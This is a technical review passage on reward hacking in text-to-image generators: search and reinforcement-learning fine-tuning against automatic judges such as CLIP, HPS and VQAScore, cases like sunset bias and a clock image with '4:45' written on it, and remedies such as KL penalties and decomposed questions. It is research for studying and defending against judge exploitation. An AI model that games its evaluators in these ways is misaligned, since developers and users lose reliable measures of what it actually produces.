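Ma and colleagues saw verifier hacking, the search version of reward hacking, when they used FLUX.1-dev and searched for images with high aesthetic scores. As the aesthetic score rose, the CLIP score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. When they searched for high CLIP scores instead, the CLIP score rose to 0.82 and the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.68.

Riise and colleagues saw the same trade-off with Infinity, and searching harder barely worsened it. Random search with the aesthetic predictor lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.68 with 54 images and 0.67 with 390. Beam search with 390 images raised the aesthetic score much higher, but the CLIP score was again 0.67. We would expect this if attractive images fit their prompts slightly worse on average, because selecting for attractiveness could then lower the fit only to the average for attractive images.

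The harm was also small by a broader measure. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, rate images on five aspects, including originality and accuracy to the prompt. Its average rating rose from 84.3 to 86.0 after the aesthetic search. But accuracy was only one of the five aspects, so the average could hide a drop in it. A CLIP score is no better at detecting wrong arrangements.

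Ma and colleagues argue that search is relatively safe because the selected images stay within the distribution the generator learned. By contrast, changing the generator's weights can make every image worse.

For random search, a simple bound makes this argument precise. A particular kind of image can win only if it appears among the $N$ candidates, so if it makes up a fraction $p$ of the generator's output,

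$$P(\text{selected})\le 1-(1-p)^N\le Np$$

Best-of-195 selection can raise the rate of a one-in-a-million glitch to at most 195 in a million, however highly the judge scores it. This bound offers little protection against wrong arrangements, which are already common. If they occur in 20% of images ($p=0.2$), the bound on their rate after selection with $N=195$ is practically 1.

Ma and colleagues did find that variety got worse because the judge could not detect it. They searched for images of particular classes, such as a breed of dog, using a judge that scored how clearly each image showed its class. As the search went on, individual images improved but the set became less varied. Variety is a property of the whole set, and the judge scored one image at a time. Local search reduced the loss of variety by staying close to each random starting point, but the loss returned when the search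 took larger steps.

### Searching with gradients

Many judges are differentiable, so a program can calculate how to change the starting noise to raise the score. This can produce images that random search would almost never find, and the bound above no longer applies.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked an existing method, Direct Noise Optimization, for an image of a fly with a high aesthetic score, and it produced a high-scoring image with no fly. When the score rewarded darkness, the method made almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. The method limited how far the noise could move, but even a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image.

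MIRA, the method Zhai and colleagues propose, penalizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the images before and after optimization. On a separate measure of how far the images had moved from the generator's usual output, MIRA scored 0.063 and the older method 0.281. People preferred MIRA's images in 80% of comparisons on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in 56% on the newer SDXL. MIRA had only a small advantage over plain selection when the judge was an ordinary aesthetic predictor. With equal running time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to best-of-50 in 53% of comparisons. Zhai and colleagues did not measure arrangement separately, so their results do not show whether the penalty protects it.

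*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduced hacking by using two judges. One supplied the gradients for improving each image, and the other picked the best result. In a test with eight candidates, 49.2% of the selected images showed the requested class according to a third model, compared with 35.8% when one judge did both jobs. A second judge can catch images that exploit the first one's errors, but two judges that are both blind to arrangement would still miss errors in arrangement.

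Zhang and colleagues also searched on compositional prompts, but they used the benchmark's own scorer as the judge, so the judge could measure the property being tested. Their depth-first search, which backtracks when an unfinished image scores too low, needed as little as half the computing of best-of-N. This result helps in comparing search algorithms, but it does not test what happens with a blind judge.

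### Search without a trained generator

Search can work even without most of the generator. In *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a system that describes an image as a sequence of codes, from broad content to details. Normally, a trained model chooses the codes to fit the prompt. Gao and colleagues instead drew candidate codes at random and used beam search to keep the ones the judge scored highest.

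Search over randomly chosen codes produced the right object for 79% of single-object prompts and both objects for 32% of two-object prompts. When the trained model chose the codes, search raised the figures from 97% to 100% for single-object prompts and from 48% to 81% for two-object prompts. Ma and colleagues' argument is little reassurance about the random version, because its images have no text-trained distribution to stay within. Only the judge connects the picture to the prompt, so if the judge could not detect a correct arrangement, nothing would favor it.

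Gao and colleagues also searched with ImageReward and the trained model, and found that the ImageReward score improved more than GenEval accuracy did. They think this is because ImageReward gives a continuous score, while GenEval is pass or fail. ImageReward's weakness on spatial relations is another possible reason. They report that search exploits the judge's weaknesses once it has enough computing power.

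### Wrong arrangements among the winners

None of these studies counted how many of the top-scoring images had the right objects in the wrong arrangement. They report average scores from automatic graders, and those scores combine missing objects, wrong colors and wrong positions. Judges used in search often have the same limitation. Mun and colleagues point out that search methods commonly rely on a single overall score, which gives little information about which part of a prompt an image got wrong.

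Bucciarelli and colleagues come closest to such a count by reporting GenEval results for each category. With the compressed image as the judge's input and 11 candidates per prompt, the selected images were correct for 90.5% of the prompts that asked only for two objects, but for only 49.0% of those that also gave each object a color. The generator seldom left out an object or got a single object's color wrong, so many of the failures probably came from putting colors on the wrong objects.

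## What happens when the generator is trained against the judge?

Training a generator against a biased judge can spread the bias to most of the generator's images. In one 2026 experiment, the share of images with sunset lighting rose from 2.2% to over 80%. Training does not correct flaws that the judge cannot detect, and without a KL penalty they can get worse.

### How reinforcement learning changes a generator

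GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning introduced earlier, repeats a short loop. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out for flow-matching models, the family that includes most current image generators:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. Score every image with the judge.
3. Compare each score with the group's average.
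4. Adjust the weights so that above-average images become more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.
5. Repeat with the adjusted generator.

The comparison in step 3 gives each image an "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A flow-matching model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the finished image, so it has little chance to try alternatives. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first paper to apply this kind of training to such models, added randomness at every step without changing the overall distribution of images. It also used 10 denoising steps during training instead of the usual 40, because rough images were good enough to compare.

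Step 5 lets training go further than selection. Suppose one image in a thousand has a feature that raises the judge's score, and each round of training doubles the odds of that feature. After ten rounds, about half of all images have it. Best-of-N would need about 700 candidates for every prompt to get the same result. Small changes can also add up, because every image depends on the same weights. A generator rewarded for slightly brighter colors in each round can end up producing more intense colors than it ever did before.

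Under this formula, a blind judge also affects training differently from a biased one. If all the images in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that group. But if the scores differ even slightly, dividing by their standard deviation makes the advantages as large as those from big score differences. A slight bias in the judge can therefore have a strong effect on training when nothing else separates the images' scores.

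### Early results with Stable Diffusion

In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 against CLIP, the similar model BLIP-2, and two judges trained on human preferences, ImageReward and PickScore. The trained generators sometimes left out objects, added objects the prompt did not mention, drew the wrong number, or got the relations between objects wrong.

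To find out how reliable the judges were, Kim and colleagues had three people label each of 27,500 images. For prompts that named two objects, such as "a bird and an umbrella", CLIP scored a correct image above a wrong one 72% of the time. For prompts that specified a number of objects, it did so only 60% of the time. PickScore's figures were 79% and 73%. Guessing would give 50%. The two-object prompts did not specify an arrangement, so these results don't show how well the judges assess position or whether colors match the right objects.

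Their remedy, TextNorm, compares an image's score for the real prompt $c_0$ with its scores for similar but wrong prompts $c_1,\dots,c_m$, such as "three dogs" when the user asked for two:

$$\frac{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m}e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

Combined with an ensemble of ImageReward and PickScore, this raised accuracy to 84% for two objects and 81% for numbers. But it can't help a judge that gives a prompt and its swapped version the same score for every image. If the swapped prompt is the only alternative, the fraction is one half whether the picture is right or wrong.

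Kim and colleagues then trained generators with TextNorm, and people compared the results on 30 prompts. Reinforcement learning improved the fit to the prompt considerably but made the images look worse. The researchers suspect this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that were mainly about fit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images, improved fit less but with little or no loss of quality.

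### Preference scores and object detectors

Hong and colleagues, whose test of 202 image pairs appeared in the first section, made the most detailed comparison of rewards. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a one-billion-parameter generator, for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards: the preference score HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the two combined, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt. During training, they also scored the images with several other judges.

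Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM, which measure whether the right objects are present and whether the image fits the prompt. The measurements for this run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward's own score but lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. These generators made simpler, less varied scenes with the objects in the center. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colors were still over-saturated.

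A lower detector score does not always mean worse composition. GenEval's detector became less reliable as images looked less like its training photographs, and over-saturated images could cause the same problem. But ORM's score also fell, so detector error is less likely to explain the whole drop.

Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade images on WISE, a benchmark of world knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the picture should show mooncakes. They repeated the experiment with the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. "Consistency" measures how well the image fits the prompt's intended meaning.

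| Reward used in training | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

All four rewards improved the smaller generator's consistency and realism. In the larger, better generator, HPS lowered both, and Grounding DINO lowered realism. One possible reason is that a weak generator has many obvious faults that even a poor judge can help correct, while a better generator has fewer.

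*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with CLIP as the only reward, adjusting the generator directly with gradients from the judge rather than using reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while scores from two preference models had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Ba and colleagues argue that judges are easier to exploit when they are worse at predicting human preferences. In their tests, CLIP predicted these preferences correctly 60% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 88% for the best judge. They did not measure arrangement separately, so the experiment does not show what happens to it when the judge is barely sensitive to it.

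### Defects that the judges did not penalize

Every setting in Hong and colleagues' experiments produced malformed objects, including a human body with a bear's head. The results on the 202 image pairs help explain why. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly fail to detect such defects and scored most pairs as ties, which give the generator no extra reward for the sound image.

HPS never scored the two images in a pair equally, but its choices were close to random. In one pair, showing rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the sound image 0.3293 and the defective one 0.3362, while Grounding DINO gave both 0.4. If these two images formed a whole group, the HPS scores would produce advantages of −1 and +1, so training would push firmly toward the defective image. Across many pairs, such pushes would mostly cancel out. But MANIQA, a model that rates image quality, seems biased toward the defective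 images, since it scored them higher in 122 of the 202 pairs.

Training may have left the defects unchanged. This explanation fits Hong and colleagues' measurements and is simpler than their own, which is that the defects are a loophole the generator exploits. On a separate benchmark that checks whether objects look realistic, the smaller generator scored 0.76 before training and 0.76 to 0.78 after training with any of the four rewards.

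They then built ArtifactReward, a judge for the missing property. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. A program improved the wording of the question by collecting wrong answers, prompting a model to explain what had caused them, and keeping the revised questions that worked best. This took only about 200 labeled images. ArtifactReward scored the sound image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and the defective one higher in 39.

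Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised the smaller generator's score on the realism benchmark from 0.76 to 0.93. For the larger generator, Hong and colleagues report that realism on WISE rose from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the untrained generator's 0.547. But consistency rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the untrained generator's 0.434. ArtifactReward could detect malformed objects, but it did little to improve fit to the prompt because it never assessed it.

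### What a KL penalty protects

If a judge cannot see a property, a KL penalty should help to keep that property as it was in the original generator. The *Flow-GRPO* experiments provide a test in which composition is visible to the judge and image quality is hidden. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's judge. The reward gave partial credit. For a prompt asking for $N$ objects, an image with $\hat N$ objects earned

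$$1-\frac{|\hat N-N|}{N}$$

so three dogs instead of four earned 0.75. The generator's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95% on prompts that were not in the training set. The same judge supplied the reward and the final score, but Bhatnagar's human checks, described earlier, confirm that training this generator against GenEval's judge greatly improved positions.

Without a KL penalty, the generator's image quality fell. With a suitable penalty, the generator reached the same reward and kept its image quality, but training took longer. Improving composition therefore did not require losing image quality.

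Liu and colleagues also trained the generator on PickScore, which rewards both visual quality and fit to the prompt. This time, image quality held up without a KL penalty, but variety collapsed. As in the search experiments, the judge scored one image at a time, so it could not detect the loss. In both experiments, the property that got worse was one the judge did not measure. This is the clearest evidence that training can damage a property simply because the judge does not measure it, though a slight bias toward plain or typical images could have contributed.

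Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and early stopping were not equivalent, whereas *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty for text worked no better than stopping early. The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues measured image quality separately from the reward, while the text study combined everything into one gold score.

However, their quality measurements came from four automatic judges, and two of these, Aesthetic Score and DeQA, were no better than chance at scoring the well-formed image higher in Hong and colleagues' pairs. A generator could keep its quality scores and still draw more malformed objects.

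Other training runs also suggest that a moderate penalty helps. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes training a nine-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 on several rewards at once. A penalty with $\beta=0.001$ reduced early reward hacking on PickScore and a version of HPS. It also improved the final GenEval 2 result without lowering any of the final rewards.

### Unrequested people and illustrations

A KL penalty gives weaker protection against bias, because the higher score for images with the favored feature can outweigh the penalty. If a judge adds a bonus $b$ for some feature, the optimal distribution multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{b/\beta}$, other things being equal. Suppose 20% of images are vivid and the judge adds 0.1 for vivid color. The share of vivid images rises to 40% with $\beta=0.1$ and to 97% with $\beta=0.02$.

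Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, found two biases of this kind while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their judge was built on the same generator and trained on about 800,000 human comparisons. By step 780, the generator was adding people to some images and turning others into anime or illustration, though the prompts had asked for neither. The researchers noticed that the judge tended to score images with people higher, and found that it also favored attractive images with small mismatches over plainer ones that followed the prompt exactly.

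PickScore, which the researchers did not use for training, rose with the judge's score at first, then leveled off or fell. A KL penalty and tighter limits on each update delayed the hacking. The researchers illustrate both patterns with examples but do not report how often each occurred, so the size of the effect is unclear. The direction of the change still points to bias, as does the over-saturated color from HPS in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because in each case training moved the images toward something the judge favored.

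### A critic that added sunsets

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* measures how far a known bias can spread. The judge is a critic, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. Instead of scoring an image, it lists what is wrong with it and writes an improved prompt. A copy of the generator, called the teacher, receives the improved prompt, and training pulls the generator's output for the original prompt toward the teacher's.

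The researchers added one line to the critic's instructions, telling it to describe every scene as lit by warm, golden sunset light. This barely affected its judgment of errors. On the same images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it made the same pass-or-fail decision as the ordinary critic about 99% of the time.

The habit spread because of how the training signal works. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. The original prompt, $c$, already asks for four, so repeating the correction would change nothing. The critic therefore writes a longer prompt, $r$, with four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. If $v(p)$ is the direction in which the teacher would move a noisy image under prompt $p$, the simplest method, called the positive self-teacher, trains the generator to change by

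$$v(r)-v(c)$$

Both prompts ask for four monkeys, so most of the difference is the log and the sunset. A second method, the cross-author pair, replaces $c$ with a short description of the flawed image, "three brown monkeys". The difference then includes the correct count as well as all the added scenery. The researchers' own method, Hindsight Twins, compares $r$ with a copy of $r$ that has three monkeys instead of four. The scenery appears in both prompts and largely cancels, which leaves mainly the correction.

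The table shows the results with the sunset critic. The accuracy columns give official GenEval 2 scores, which are not percentages of correct images. Another vision-language model estimated how many images had sunset light.

| Training method | SD 3.5 Medium: accuracy | Sunset | Qwen-Image-2512: accuracy | Sunset | FLUX.2-klein: accuracy | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 2.2% | 31.8 | 1.4% | 23.5 | 2.7% |
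| Positive self-teacher | 19.4 | 82.1% | 31.2 | 87.1% | 22.8 | 85.0% |
| Cross-author pair | 16.0 | 99.6% | 37.6 | 98.6% | 26.7 | 89.9% |
| Hindsight Twins | 30.2 | 2.4% | 49.3 | 1.2% | 25.4 | 2.1% |

The positive self-teacher did not improve accuracy on any of the three generators, but it put sunsets in more than 80% of their images. The cross-author pair made Stable Diffusion less accurate and the other two generators more accurate. The researchers trained and tested Qwen-Image-2512 on the same prompts, so its gains may be larger than they would be on new prompts.

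Adding the scenery bias back into the Hindsight Twins signal at a quarter of its full weight was enough to put sunsets in 95.4% of Stable Diffusion's images. Even the ordinary critic changed the backgrounds. With no instruction about style, it added settings or lighting to between 59% and 74% of its revised prompts, depending on the generator. Under the positive self-teacher, the share of Stable Diffusion images with plain backgrounds fell from 62% to 48%.

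The generator learned to add sunsets from the critic's descriptions. No score rewarded it for them, so this is bias but not reward hacking in the strict sense. The final evaluation, GenEval 2, also does not penalize unrequested lighting. A developer who looked only at that score would see the cross-author pair raise Qwen-Image-2512 from 31.8 to 37.6 and miss that nearly every image now had a sunset.

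Random errors did much less damage. When the researchers replaced half of the critic's usable feedback with feedback meant for other prompts, accuracy for the cross-author pair on Stable Diffusion fell only from 30.2 to 27.8, and unwanted styles did not become more common. With the sunset critic, whose verdicts were almost unchanged, accuracy under the same method ended at 16.0, below the untrained generator.

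## Which judge designs help, and what do they leave open?

The judges that agree best with people query a vision-language model separately about each requirement in the prompt. This works only if the questions specify which property belongs to which object. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary images, and a judge that does well on those can still fail on images optimized to score well.

### One question about the whole prompt

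The simplest design puts the entire prompt into one question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, call it VQAScore, after "visual question answering". With $x$ for the image and $c$ for the prompt, the score is the probability that a vision-language model gives to the answer "yes":

$$\mathrm{VQAScore}(x,c)=P\left(\text{“yes”}\mid x,\ \text{“Does this figure show }c\text{?”}\right)$$

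VQAScore's model processes the words in order and together with the image, so it may be able to distinguish "the moon is over the cow" from "the cow is over the moon". On Winoground, CLIP matched both captions to the right pictures in 11.5% of the groups, VQAScore in 57.5% and people in 88.5%; chance is 25%. VQAScore's best model, CLIP-FlanT5, uses CLIP's image encoder, which also suggests that the encoder captures more about arrangement than CLIP's score uses.

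VQAScore needs only one model call per image, but its single number doesn't show which part of the prompt the generator got wrong. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) points out that VQAScores tend to be high, even on tasks that generators usually fail. Human labelers in the study found that five generators got every counting prompt wrong, although four of them matched colors to objects correctly more than 90% of the time.

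### Splitting the prompt into questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, split the prompt up. A language model lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", it asks "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second language model removes questions whose answers it cannot confirm from the prompt. A vision-language model then answers the rest, 6.3 per prompt on average, by looking at the image. If $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat a_i$ the model's answer, the score is the share of matches:

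$$\mathrm{TIFA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat a_i=a_i\right]$$

TIFA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIP.

But splitting the prompt into questions can make the judge miss composition again. If the language model turns "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" into "is there a cube?", "is there a sphere?", "is something red?" and "is something blue?", images A, B and C from the first section all get four yeses, even if the vision-language model answers every question correctly. Like the crude word-matching judge, these questions only check for each word separately. Asking "is the cube red?" ties the color to the shape and so catches B, which has the colors swapped, but catching C also requires asking whether the cube is on top of the sphere.

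In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) use a language model to break the prompt into objects, attributes paired with their object, and relations paired with both of their objects. The language model then writes one yes-or-no question for each and records which questions depend on others. This record is needed because models answering the questions would sometimes say that an image contained no motorcycle and also that the motorcycle was blue. With it, the judge skips the question about color if it finds no motorcycle. Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% for TIFA.

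Single-fact questions can miss errors when a prompt names two objects of the same kind. For "a red cube on top of a blue cube", the judge might ask whether there is a red cube, whether there is a blue cube, and whether one cube is on top of another. A picture with the blue cube on top passes all three. The judge has to ask whether the red cube is on top of the blue one, which combines color and position. Lin and colleagues found a similar failure with the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". One question from the scene-graph method was "is the someone talking on the phone?", and the answer is still yes if the two people's moods are swapped.

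With CLIP-FlanT5 answering the questions, TIFA matched both Winoground captions to the right pictures in 19.3% of groups, and the scene-graph method did so in 11.5%, both below chance. Ties probably explain part of this, because two pictures often get the same score when the score just counts correct answers, and Winoground treats a tie as a failure. Some models also tend to answer "yes". LLaVA-1.5, which Lin and colleagues also tested, said yes to 80% of the scene-graph questions whose correct answer was no.

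### Averaging probabilities over the parts

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, keeps the separate questions but replaces the yes-or-no answers with probabilities. Templates produce one question per requirement, so no language model can leave one out. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer to question $i$, the two versions of the score are

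$$\mathrm{AM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\qquad\qquad \mathrm{GM}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

AM is the arithmetic mean and GM is the geometric mean. For the cube and sphere, the five questions are whether there is a cube, there is a sphere, the cube is red, the sphere is blue, and the cube is on top of the sphere. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to each requirement the image meets and 0.05 to each one it doesn't. The second column of the table uses the four questions that ignore which color goes with which shape.

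| Image | Four unconnected questions, AM | Five connected questions, AM | Five connected questions, GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B (colors swapped) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| C (positions swapped) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| D (sphere missing) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

With the unconnected questions, the geometric mean is also 0.95 for A, B and C, so a different way of averaging can't repair them.

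With the connected questions, both means rank A first, but they can disagree when the model is less certain. Suppose a prompt has ten requirements. One image gets 0.99 for nine of them and 0.05 for the last, and another gets 0.85 for all ten. The arithmetic mean favors the first image, by 0.90 to 0.85, and the geometric mean favors the second, by 0.85 to 0.73. If the probabilities are accurate and independent, the second image has a 20% chance of meeting every requirement, and the first has a 5% chance. The geometric mean always ranks images of the same prompt in the order of this chance, so it is the better choice for best-of-N. In reward training, it also gives a larger reward for correcting a single remaining error. Going from C to A adds 0.42 to the geometric mean and 0.18 to the arithmetic mean.

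Kamath and colleagues compared these judges on human-labeled images using AUROC, the chance that a correct image scores higher than a wrong one. With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, the arithmetic version 93.0%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. VQAScore with GPT-4o reached 91.2%. Soft-TIFA's lead is modest, but it also held up better on newer generators.

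The AUROC figures pool images from many prompts and generators, so a judge can raise its AUROC by giving lower scores to hard prompts. That doesn't help in best-of-N, where all the candidates share a prompt. GenEval 2 also builds its prompts from different kinds of objects, so it doesn't test the two-cubes problem.

### Detectors and specialized questions

Judges built on object detectors need little compute and apply explicit rules for counts and positions. But Hu and colleagues point out that these judges miss activities, materials, shapes and weather. The judges also depend on what the detector learned to recognize, which is why GenEval's judge rejected so many correct images from newer generators. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with artistic styles that were rare in the detector's training data.

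Hayes and colleagues use a vision-language model but write a separate question template for each of 27 kinds of failure. For a counting prompt, the model counts the objects in the image, and a language model compares the number with the prompt. Because the answer is a number, a model that tends to answer yes has less opportunity to do so. But the judge only checks for failures that someone has listed.

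### Rules learned from preferences

A developer can also let human choices determine what the judge checks. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, start from 256 pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. A vision-language model explains each choice and turns the explanation into general rules. The judge scores both images on every rule, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices, dropping rules that add little. Pairs that the judge still gets wrong become the source of new rules. The final score is

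$$r(x,c)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,P\left(\text{“yes”}\mid x,c,\text{rule }j\right)$$

Learning the rules takes two to four hours on four GPUs, far less than training a preference model, but applying them takes a lot of compute. With 20 rules, every image needs 20 model calls. Each step of the researchers' training runs generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts, so scoring them takes 23,040 calls per step.

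On a benchmark of 1,000 human preferences, the rules raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 58.0% (counting ties as half) to 62.5%. HPSv3, which was trained on far more comparisons, reached 59.4%.

The rules are also in plain language, so a developer can look for blind spots by reading them. In the set learned for Qwen3-VL-8B from HPSv3's preference data, the rule with the largest weight is about lighting, color and atmosphere. No rule specifically covers where objects should be, and one prioritizes visual impact over object counts when an image looks much better overall. The regression can only recover what influenced people's choices, so the rules will rarely cover arrangement if people seldom chose images for it.

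### Combining judges

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic scores with human ratings of 2,400 images. The table gives rank correlations for six of the scores in five of the eight categories.

| Judge | Color | Position in 2D | Position in 3D | Counting | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
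| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

No judge was best at everything. With about 300 images per category, differences of a few hundredths in correlation mean little. The images also came from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The correlations are a poor test of whether a judge can detect composition. CLIP's scores have a 0.37 correlation with human ratings for 2D position even though CLIP barely registers position, probably because people also gave low ratings to images with missing objects.

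Kasaei and colleagues also found that the question-based scores often cluster near 1.0, which makes good images hard to tell apart. In GRPO, small random differences between these scores could become large training signals.

The researchers recommend combining judges that complement each other. Averaging does reduce errors that differ from judge to judge, but it cannot restore a property that all of them miss. If $r_k$ is judge $k$'s score and $w_k$ its weight, the average scores of images A and B differ by

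$$\sum_k w_k\left(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\right)$$

When every judge scores the two images equally, every term is zero, whatever the weights. A vote, or a rule that takes the lowest score, would also end in a tie.

Even when one judge detects the error, averaging can cancel out its score. Suppose one of four judges scores A higher than B by 0.5 because B has the colors swapped. Two others score them equally, and the fourth scores B higher by 0.6 because B is more vivid. B then wins on average. If all four judges had to approve an image, the first judge could reject B on its own, but more correct images would be rejected too. If each judge independently rejected 10% of correct images, together they would reject 34%.

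ReNO is a search method that adjusts an image's starting noise to raise its scores from CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and a version of HPS. Ba and colleagues list it among the methods that still suffer from reward hacking. There may also be no good fixed weights for combining these scores. When Kasaei and colleagues fitted all 12 scores to the human ratings, PickScore had a large positive weight for color and a large negative one for position in 3D. Such weights can be unstable when the scores overlap, but they give little reason to use the same mix on every prompt. It makes more sense to find out which property the existing judges miss and add a judge for it, as Hong and colleagues did with ArtifactReward.

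### A second judge as a check

A second judge can be more useful for checking the optimized images than as part of the score being optimized. If the optimized score rises while an independent judge's score falls, the generator is probably exploiting the first judge. When both scores rise, the images may be better, or both judges may be making the same error. Two judges that each pass 20% of wrong images will both pass 4% of them if their errors are independent, and 20% if their errors are identical. A judge from another model family is more likely to make different errors.

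The AutoRubric-T2I training runs had this kind of check, because the reward model and the benchmark graders came from different companies. Qwen3-VL-8B supplied the rewards for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GPT-4o graded TIIF, according to Kamath and colleagues, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded UniGenBench++, according to Marjit and colleagues. With short prompts, training on HPSv3 raised the TIIF score from 65.3 to 68.8 but lowered the UniGenBench++ score from 61.0 to 58.8. Training on the rules learned from HPSv3's data raised both, to 71.6 and 62.7.

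The evidence on relations between objects was mixed. After training on those rules, the UniGenBench++ score for relations rose from 66.8 to 71.8 with short prompts and from 70.4 to 71.0 with long ones. The TIIF score for relations fell from 76.6 to 76.2 with short prompts and from 73.5 to 69.8 with long ones. The benchmarks use different prompts, so these results do not necessarily mean that the graders would score the same images differently. If the rules do not specifically cover position, there is little reason to expect consistent improvement.

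A judge with a new name may not be independent of existing models. Marjit and colleagues trained two small judges on 250,000 examples that Qwen3-VL-235B had evaluated, with no human ratings. The judges take little compute to run, and the researchers report that they agree with people better overall than existing judges do across 11 benchmarks. But they probably inherited some of the larger model's blind spots, which would make them a weak check on a generator trained with rewards from a Qwen model.

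### Accuracy on optimized images

The AUROC of 94.5% was measured on images that nobody had selected or optimized for a high Soft-TIFA score. If one image in 10,000 fools the judge, the AUROC will hardly change, but an optimizer can seek out those images.

In an example from *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), the researchers searched for an image of an analog clock showing 4:45, using gradients from a vision-language model that judged each image by answering "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search found an image with "4:45" written on the clock face, and the judge scored it highly.

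The researchers tried two remedies. One was a longer question that ruled out such tricks. This worked when there were few tricks to exclude, but with four or more conditions the judge became hard to interpret and the search got stuck on mediocre images. The other was to add up the answers to three simpler questions: whether the hour hand points between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand points at 9, and whether the second hand points at 12. This needed more model calls but was more robust in practice. The researchers do not report how often either remedy worked.

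The three questions also describe what a clock's hands look like at 4:45, which the prompt does not. An automatic method that only split up the prompt might produce "is there a clock?" and "does it show 4:45?", which would leave the loophole open.

Milder optimization has gone better. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) generated nine images per prompt and kept the one with the highest VQAScore. People rated the selected images as better matches to their prompts, and selecting by VQAScore improved the ratings more than selecting by the other scores. But picking the best of nine changes the output distribution only slightly, with a KL divergence of about 1.3, so this is weak evidence about heavier search or training.

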